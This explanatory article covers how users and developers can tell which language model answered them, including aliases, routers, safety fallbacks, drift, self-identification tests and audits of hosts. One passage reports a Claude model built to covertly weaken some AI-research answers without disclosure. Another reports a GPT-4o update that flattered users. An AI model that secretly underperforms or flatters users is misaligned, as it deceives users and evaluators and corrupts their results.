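# Which AI model produced this output, and which model suits the task: provenance and transparency of language models

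## What a model name refers to

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies develop such models, and many more companies sell access to them or build them into chatbots, search engines and word processors. Most people know the models by names such as GPT, Claude or Llama. Such a name usually covers several models, each in several versions, rather than a single product with fixed properties. A company can also run any one version in ways that change its answers.

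Anyone who relies on a model's output needs to know which model produced it and which model suits the task. A scientist who wants to repeat a colleague's experiment has to know which model the colleague used. Someone choosing a subscription for an office will probably start from public test scores, but a score applies only to the model that was tested, which may not be the one that answers the customer. Choosing a suitable model therefore depends on knowing which model produces the output.

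### From weights to a name

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the program turns an input into a prediction. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of those weights. Some developers publish their weights for download, as Meta does with Llama, and any company with the right hardware can host these open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access to the models.

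Software reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. It sends a request naming the model to an endpoint, which is a network address. The name may refer to one fixed snapshot, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. The two kinds of name can follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its introduction in May 2026 and new snapshots in June, August and October, so the name referred to four snapshots in a little over four months.

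Everyday names are even less precise. "GPT-6" could mean GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all of which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna per token (a token is the word or word fragment that models read and write). One model can also have several names. Bruckner (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that the catalogue of OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, routinely lists the same weights under a rolling alias, a dated name, a free tier and several speed or reasoning variants.

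One snapshot can also run at different levels of numerical precision. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but each number less precise, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) examined the hosts of 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter in October 2026. The hosts declared precisions from 16-bit down to 4-bit, and some declared none. Prices for a single model differed by up to a factor of thirty.

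A model may also receive text that the user never typed. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or an app's developer places before the user's message. It can set the tone, forbid subjects or give the model a name. Sometimes added text shows up only in the number of tokens billed. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models with no system prompt. It was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus stayed the same on every message, so someone was adding over a thousand tokens of fixed text. Parikh could not see that text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

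An answer also depends on the rest of the product, including search tools, safety filters and often a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally alter behaviour.

### Why identical requests get different answers

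A model computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token $i$:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that an app's developer can often choose. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Two identical requests will then produce different first tokens about half the time, and the rest of each output will build on that different start. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the highest-scoring token rises to 87%. At zero, the software always takes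 the highest-scoring token.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's answers repeatable, but often doesn't. Hosts process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects rounding in the arithmetic. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Parikh cites a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, at temperature zero, gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000. Some models no longer offer the setting. OpenAI, for example, accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. A customer who gets two different answers under one name therefore can't tell whether the model changed without collecting many answers and running a statistical test.

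### Substitution, degradation and drift

The essay *The line in the response object* (2026), first published on the news site MarkTechPost, distinguishes three ways a name can fail to match the model behind it: substitution, degradation and drift.

Substitution means serving a different model from the one named. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for covert cases, in which the provider bills for the advertised model but runs another. Parikh found an endpoint on OpenRouter that offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. Among 94 candidate models, Gemma 4 was the closest match for the endpoint's one-word answers to 96 everyday questions, and Maverick ranked 91st. The endpoint's bills also followed Gemma 4's token counts. In the same audit, 92 of 96 endpoints matched their advertised models, so outright substitution looks uncommon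 on OpenRouter, at least for the 13 open-weight models they offered. Substitution can also be disclosed. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This is a fallback, in which the provider sends a request to a second model when the first is unavailable or a safeguard blocks the request.

Degradation means serving the named model at lower quality, for example by quantizing it. Whether a 4-bit copy counts as the same model is partly a matter of definition. Chauvin and colleagues treat two endpoints as equivalent only if both would give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. A quantized copy will usually fail that standard, and so will the original model after its system prompt changes. Parikh instead asks which known model an endpoint most resembles, which allows for small differences.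 This looser standard is enough for someone who wants to know whose model wrote a text, but it doesn't help a customer who paid for full precision.

Drift is a change in behaviour while the name stays the same. It can happen when an alias moves to a new snapshot, or when the weights stay fixed but the system serving them changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the weights are public. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or a new system prompt. When the team asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

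The categories overlap. A host that moves from 16-bit to 4-bit weights on a Tuesday degrades the model, and its regular customers experience drift.

### A report written through an app, a gateway and a host

Suppose a consultant drafts a report in a writing app with a button labelled "AI draft". The app's developer has chosen Llama 4 Maverick. When the consultant presses the button, the app adds a system prompt about tone and format, sets a temperature and sends the request to OpenRouter with the model's name. OpenRouter passes the request to a host. By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, it picks the host at random, favouring those with better price, speed and reliability in recent traffic. If that host fails, another takes over. The host chooses the precision at which it runs the weights and may add its own prompt. The text then returns through OpenRouter to the app.

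The app may display a model's name or only its own brand, and the consultant has no way to check either. In *Which version of GPT-4o is used in Replit's AI integrations?* (2026), a customer of Replit, a platform for building apps, asked whether its GPT-4o was a dated snapshot or the alias. The customer was planning a project and needed to know because the alias might stop working within months.

The developer sees much more. Bruckner could log the reported model name, the host and the token count for each response from OpenRouter. The developer can also limit requests to chosen hosts or levels of precision and switch off the backup hosts. But the developer still has to trust the host about which weights it runs. If the gateway had picked the host that ran Gemma 4, the catalogue would still have listed the model as an 8-bit Llama 4 Maverick, and the developer would have been billed for about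 three more tokens per message than with the other hosts.

To check a model's identity without relying on the host's word, the developer can compare it with a reference model, a copy of known authenticity, or look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's answers that helps to identify it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and weights it is running, would be more direct, but it requires the host's cooperation. A developer who buys through a shadow API, a resold service whose seller claims to pass requests to an official model but does not document the route, may not know which host to ask.

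A client who opens the report a year later has only the text, which the consultant has probably edited. If the provider added a watermark, a statistical pattern that a key holder can detect, it might survive in the text. The file might also carry Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about its origin that follow the open C2PA standard. Otherwise, the client can ask the consultant, who can ask the developer, whose logs contain the host's claim about which model it ran. Repeating the request may be impossible by then, because the model may have been removed. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave six months' notice of the removal of three image models, including one whose name ended in "latest".

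### Asking the model

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) put the question "What model are you?" to 25 models through their APIs and collected ten valid answers from each. All 250 answers were checked by hand against the model name in the request. Only 20 answers, or 8%, gave the exact model. Another 56.4% were correct but incomplete, and most of these named just the company or the model family. The remaining 35.6% were wrong, and most of these named a different company's model.

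Repeatedly asking a model which model it is does not help much. Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3 supplied all 20 exact answers, ten each. Claude Sonnet 5 returned "GPT-5" all ten times, and DeepSeek V4 Flash returned "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times. The study treats the name in the request as the truth, so if another model was substituted and output its own correct name, the answer would count as wrong. This probably accounts for at most a few of the errors.

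Models misidentify themselves mostly because of their training. A model has no access to its own weights or to the label on its endpoint. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, explain that without specific training on its identity, a model continues patterns from its general training text, which contains many references to other models. Of the 27 models they questioned, 7 misidentified themselves. Li's team then compared how these models write, found clearly different habits, and concluded that the false names were made up and did not indicate that one company had copied another's model. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that one model has been substituted for another.

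Developers can at least partly fix the problem with training. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain assume that models do well enough when asked directly, but the results of Yan and colleagues, on a mostly different set of models, contradict this.

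Even when a model is trained to identify itself, its answer tends to be too general. In a test reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model name. A system prompt can also override the trained answer. One of Parikh's test prompts, for example, told the models that they were "Ava, a friendly assistant".

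A self-report can still be a useful lead. The model behind the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick correctly identified itself as Gemma 4. That answer was credible because the one-word answers and the token counts also indicated Gemma 4.

### Why the choice of a model depends on its identity

Buyers comparing models look at rankings and perhaps at a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, tests and limits. The scores in both come from particular weights under particular settings, so they help a buyer only if the buyer's own requests will run on the same weights under similar settings.

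A benchmark score may come from a different model than the one named. Cai and colleagues point out that undisclosed substitution invalidates any benchmark run through a third party's API. Disclosed substitution is also a problem. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) that professional testers could not readily tell whether Claude Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. It put the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, at 100%, so a score from that test would be little evidence of how Fable 5 performs.

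A service can also change after a tester has measured the right model. On September 25, 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models understood images, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. A company that tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned invoices on September 23 and rejected it may have done so because of a bug that OpenAI fixed two days later without changing the model's name.

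## Chat services that switch or update the model behind a name

A developer who uses an API at least chooses the model name in the request. In a chat service such as ChatGPT or Claude, the company makes more of the decisions. It can send a single message to a different model mid-conversation, or replace the model behind a name for every user at once. Users often notice a change in the answers before they learn the cause, if they learn it at all.

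### The GPT-5 router

Before August 2025, paying ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that included GPT-4o for everyday questions and o3 for harder ones. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, so it takes longer and costs more to run. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it replaced most of the menu with one name. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told users they no longer needed to choose the "right" model for their tasks.

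The name GPT-5 covered several models. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's description of the product and its safety tests, a fast model called `gpt-5-main` answered most questions and a reasoning model called `gpt-5-thinking` answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and explicit requests like "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

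OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models manually and which responses they preferred. The same question could therefore go to the fast model one month and the reasoning model the next, without any new release. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so outsiders could not predict which model would answer a question.

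The system card listed `gpt-5-main` as the successor to GPT-4o and `gpt-5-thinking` as the successor to o3. Someone who had always picked o3 for tax questions might now ask GPT-5 one and get an answer from GPT-4o's successor. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that paying users still had a menu with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, so they could prevent this by choosing GPT-5 Thinking. Free users had to rely on the router or on the wording of their question.

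After GPT-5 launched, Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance, that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many people blamed the router. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust when the router switched models and to make it clearer which model was answering. Without his confirmation of a fault, the complaints would be weak evidence, because answers vary from one request to the next and people who dislike a change look for faults.

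Other users missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from the menu. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. On August 12 it also added a choice between Auto, which kept the router that had been the main feature of the GPT-5 launch, and Fast and Thinking, which bypassed it. In December 2025, OpenAI switched the router off for users on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. A redesign in March 2026 moved Auto into a submenu called "Configure", according to The Decoder.

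OpenAI also let administrators of company accounts have Auto send difficult requests to Thinking mini, a smaller model that used no credits. An employee who left ChatGPT on Auto might then get the smaller model because the company was saving money.

### Switching sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI also began using the router for safety, sending messages to a reasoning model when the router detected signs of acute distress. Late that month, users who had selected GPT-4o complained that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models message by message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

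On October 3, OpenAI changed which model answered sensitive messages. It wrote that they would now go to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, whenever the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and judged that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking.

This was a bigger step than the original router, because users who selected GPT-4o had chosen a particular model, while the name "GPT-5" openly covered several. OpenAI disclosed the policy in general terms and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That answer may be more reliable than what a model reports about itself through an API, since ChatGPT can supply the correct name in the system prompt. But users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it, and a person in acute distress is unlikely to be thinking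 about model versions.

### Choosing a model in ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI has since given paying ChatGPT users back much of their choice of model. According to *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, they select a model from a menu and then a thinking level, from Instant to Extra High or Pro, depending on their plan. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they select "Think" for a harder question.

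The names in the menu are still imprecise. "Latest" is an alias that now selects GPT-6.2 at most thinking levels. "GPT-6" selects GPT-6 Sol at every level up to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra at Pro, but the menu entry does not mention Sol. A subscriber who has read about GPT-6 Astra's test scores and selects GPT-6 at High will get GPT-6 Sol instead.

Most of ChatGPT's automatic switching for difficult questions is gone. OpenAI says that on the Plus and Pro plans, a chat using Instant stays on Instant even if the user asks ChatGPT to think harder, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI warns that older models in Enterprise and Edu workspaces may also route requests automatically for personal finance features.

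Usage limits can trigger a switch too. When a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, the service automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. Someone working through a long series of similar documents could therefore have some analysed by GPT-6 Pro and the rest by the older model.

### The Claude Fable 5 fallback

Anthropic's best-known switch between models depends on the subject of the request. In June 2026 it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted organisations. Separate AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable. At launch, they looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged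 requests instead.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some professions were affected far more often. Fable fell back to Opus for most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist who paid for Fable mostly received answers from Opus.

When the model switches, a notice appears and the response shows which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. The cause may still be unclear to the user, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, files and stored memories. For example, if a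 user asks for a summary of a long report, a passage on page 60 could trigger a switch.

Anthropic initially hid one restriction from users. The 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible. It now treats these requests as another category for fallback.

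The percentage was small, but the researchers had good reason to object. A fallback answer carries the name of the weaker model that wrote it, but the hidden restriction left Fable's name on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Users could not have told these answers from ordinary failures, so anyone testing Fable's ability to help with AI research would have recorded the wrong result.

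#### Changes since the launch

Fable was unavailable for most of June because of US export controls. When it returned on July 1, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking firm soon found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had announced a stricter classifier that would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The users were right that the service had got worse for some work, though the model had not changed.

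In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier, and in its own testing this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) lists questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among those that should now reach Fable more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

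When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it published scores for that model and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable scored 5.1 points lower. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Fable's score is more useful to a developer choosing between models for ordinary command-line work, even though Mythos's better reflects what the weights can do.

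Anthropic has kept the fallback arrangement described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and extended it to its other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity requests, while Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on some biology requests. Anthropic blocks distillation requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 outright.

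#### What the API response records

In the API, by contrast, a request that Fable's classifiers block returns a refusal by default, and a second model answers only if the developer has turned on fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then includes a `model` field naming the model that produced the answer. A marker in the text shows where one model took over from another and which category of classifier caused the switch, and a separate list records every attempt with its token counts.

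Developers can still log the wrong model. Many apps stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it, and the `model` field arrives at the start of the stream. If a classifier interrupts Fable halfway through, Opus continues from the partial text, but the opening field names only Fable. An app that relies only on that field will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses contain no takeover marker because Fable never received the request. The `model` field is correct in this case, so a developer needs to check both the field and the list of attempts.

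Testers also need to know which model answered. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records this for each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, it tested Fable "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", according to *Behold Mythos!*. The combination scored four points more than Opus 4.8 alone. That result is relevant to subscribers to Claude's apps, where fallback is on by default. Developers who leave it off will get refusals instead of some of those answers.

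All of these records are Anthropic's own statements about its servers, with no attestation from the hardware.

### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. Users posted conversations in which the model flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. By April 29, OpenAI had withdrawn the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". Anyone who asked GPT-4o that weekend whether to quit their job got advice from a version that was available for only four days, but had the same name OpenAI had used for almost a year.

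OpenAI explained the failure in two blog posts. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected more content flags.

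A model's behaviour can also change without new weights. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question at the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose for their hardest questions. Until OpenAI corrected this on February 4, users who chose Extended got less thinking time under the same label for 25 days.

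#### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many Claude users complained that answers had become worse. Some suspected Anthropic of lowering quality at busy times to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, and described three faults in the systems that served its models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5. A change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once one message was misrouted, the user's later messages tended to be misrouted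 too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

The other two faults affected how servers picked the next token. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a Thai or Chinese character might appear in the middle of an English answer. A bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips could exclude the most probable token from consideration.

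Anthropic was slow to find the causes. Its tests did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent. Anthropic's account confirms that the complaints had a real basis. Readers have only the company's word about its motive, although the mix of symptoms fits three bugs better than a single cost-saving measure.

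#### An early attempt to measure drift

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to measure such changes by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

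Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than ability. Every number in the first test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. A model that always gives the same answer can score close to 100% or close to zero on such a test without being able to recognise primes. The coding score fell for a similar reason. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted them as errors.

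Chen's team then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a fall, though a smaller one, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. They traced part of the fall to the June version's tendency to skip the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for. A different prompt might have recovered the ability, but it would not have helped a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, because the new formatting marks would still have broken the software.

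### What pinning a snapshot guarantees

Developers can avoid some of these changes by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting it by name instead of using an alias. Pinning would have prevented the change that Chen's team measured, since the March and June versions of GPT-4 were separate snapshots. It also protects against updates like the one to GPT-4o, as long as the provider keeps the older snapshot available.

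Pinning a model version would not have helped with Anthropic's faults in 2025, because they occurred in the systems around the weights. Those systems also change in normal operation. AI API Radar, a guide for developers, lists `claude-fable-5` as a pinned snapshot, but the classifiers in front of it became stricter around July 1 and looser for biology in August. A developer who sent the same hundred questions about blood tests in July and again in late August would probably have got more answers the second time, even though the name and weights had not changed. Anthropic made the August change on its own platform first, on August 6, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

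A version number doesn't always identify one fixed model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, in both ChatGPT and the API, without changing their names. ChatGPT users have even less control, because OpenAI moves their old conversations to a newer model when it retires the original. OpenAI warned GPT-5 users that "outputs may differ" when they continued an older chat.

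Pinning a model name is therefore not enough for developers who depend on stable behaviour. They can also save the model field from every response and regularly rerun a small set of their own test questions. These steps make it easier to notice a change before customers do, though they don't prevent one.

### The case for routing and the case for labels

Companies have good reasons to choose models for their users. One is that sending easy questions to a cheap model saves money. The coding company Cursor reportedly cut early testers' costs by 30% to 50% with a router, according to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026).

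Routing can also help people who never pick a model from the menu. A few days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. These figures measure use, not the quality of the answers, but they suggest that many people had been putting hard questions to a model poorly suited to them.

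The safety argument is strongest for Fable. Anthropic wrote that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed its release by weeks or months. Fallback let most users have the model sooner and gave the rest an answer from Opus instead of a refusal.

Services can keep these benefits and still disclose which model answered. A label on every answer would let a user rerun an important question on a stronger model and let a tester attribute a result correctly. It would also help settle complaints. Much of the argument over Fable's return in July was about whether Anthropic had changed the weights, and a record of the fallbacks could be used to settle that question directly. Anthropic's apps already label fallback responses, so the technical obstacles are small.

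One objection to a visible notice is that people with bad intentions can learn from it that a classifier has caught their request, which makes it easier for them to test ways around the classifier. A notice that a message has triggered a safety system might also upset someone already in distress. A model's name alone would not have revealed the shorter thinking time in January 2026, so a useful label would have to include the version and the thinking level. The concern about distress is the most serious objection, but a small model name under every answer, whether or not the service has switched models, would avoid singling anyone out.

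### Could undisclosed switching be deceptive under US law?

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive.

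A model's name could easily be material, since companies charge more for access to stronger models and advertise their test scores. Whether a switch is likely to mislead depends mostly on what the company told the customer and where. 商傳媒 reports the view that the FTC's doctrine might apply if a company buries the disclosure in its documentation and sets the default against the user's interests. It also reports that lawyers usually treat access to a model as a service rather than goods, so traditional product warranties are hard to apply and the wording of the contract matters more.

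On that reasoning, the visible Fable fallback would be hard to challenge. Anthropic announced it at launch, labels the answers and lets users turn it off. Through the API, it charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it, so customers pay Opus's rate for an answer from Opus. It also charges for some of the refusals that trigger a fallback, including those in biology, but it publishes that rule.

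It is harder to judge whether the GPT-5 router misled consumers. A reasonable consumer could have believed that GPT-5 was one model, as many did, even though OpenAI described the router publicly. But OpenAI never promised that a particular model would answer each question, and it advertised the automatic choice as a feature.

The switching of GPT-4o conversations in September 2025 looks more vulnerable. The customer had selected a named model, but another model answered without a label. OpenAI could reply that it had announced its plan to route sensitive conversations, that the switch was temporary and that it served the user's safety. Those points don't change the model name shown in the menu, but they do bear on whether a reasonable consumer was misled and whether the FTC would want to bring a case.

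Fable's hidden restriction would have been the hardest to defend, because Anthropic designed it so that users would not notice. One sentence in a 319-page document is a weak disclosure to a paying customer. But the restriction affected very few requests, and Anthropic announced its reversal within about a day, so few customers could show a loss. Customers also could not sue under Section 5, which only the FTC can enforce. They would have to rely on their contract or on a state consumer-protection law, and many of those laws allow private lawsuits.

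## Checking whether a host runs the open model it advertises

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a customer with suitable hardware can download them, run a reference model and compare its answers with a host's. This check is impossible with ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights are not public. The comparison has to be statistical, since even an honest host gives different answers to identical requests.

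*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared 31 commercial endpoints with reference models in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each of which advertised one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

For the main test, the researchers took 25 fragments, each 100 characters long, from Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. They collected 250 continuations from the host and 250 from the reference model, an average of ten per fragment from each, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens. They also tested the two smaller Llama models on 20 programming tasks and 20 general questions, with answers of up to 250 tokens.

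The researchers set rules that favoured the hosts. Running a model at 16 bits is common, so they ran the reference model at both 32 and 16 bits and counted a difference only if the host's answers differed from both. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the repeats showed a difference. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees.

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
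|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

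#### What a pass proves

How much a pass tells you depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 250 answers a side, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five models. But that figure comes from comparing tokens. Many hosts return only text, so the audit compared answers character by character, which makes differences harder to detect.

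In simulations, a character-level test of Llama 3.1 8B detected a 4-bit copy and models from other families 100% of the time. It detected two other Llama models about 75% of the time, a watermarked copy 32% of the time, and an 8-bit copy 7% of the time, barely above the allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. A pass is therefore good evidence that the host hasn't swapped Llama for another company's model, but almost no evidence about whether it uses 8-bit quantization. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, and all four of its endpoints passed.

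#### What a rejection proves

A rejection shows that the host's answers follow a different distribution from the reference model's for those prompts and settings, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a proposal for auditing hosts, separates four possibilities: an honest host whose software handles text or arithmetic differently, undisclosed quantization, a pool of servers where some run an altered version, and outright substitution.

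Perplexity's Llama 3 8B shows how hard it is to tell a substituted model from the correct one run with different settings. By the researchers' measure, its answers were about as far from those of the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were from Llama 3 8B's. Substitution could explain that distance, but the sample answers in the paper look more like the correct weights run at a lower temperature than the customer had requested, which would make the output more repetitive. When the prompt was the start of a book reference, three continuations from the reference model varied widely, while all three from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year, "St. Martin's Press, 1988".

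The auditor can also introduce a difference by mistake. Chat models expect a template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. According to the appendix to *Model Equality Testing*, the hosts' token counts matched the older Llama 3 template instead, so the researchers used that one for their reference model. If they had used the newer template, they might have flagged hosts just for leaving out the date.

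A rejection also doesn't mean that the answers are worse. On the programming tasks, differences in the distribution of answers explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap. Someone choosing a host for programming work would learn more from running a few dozen of their own tasks than from the audit result alone.

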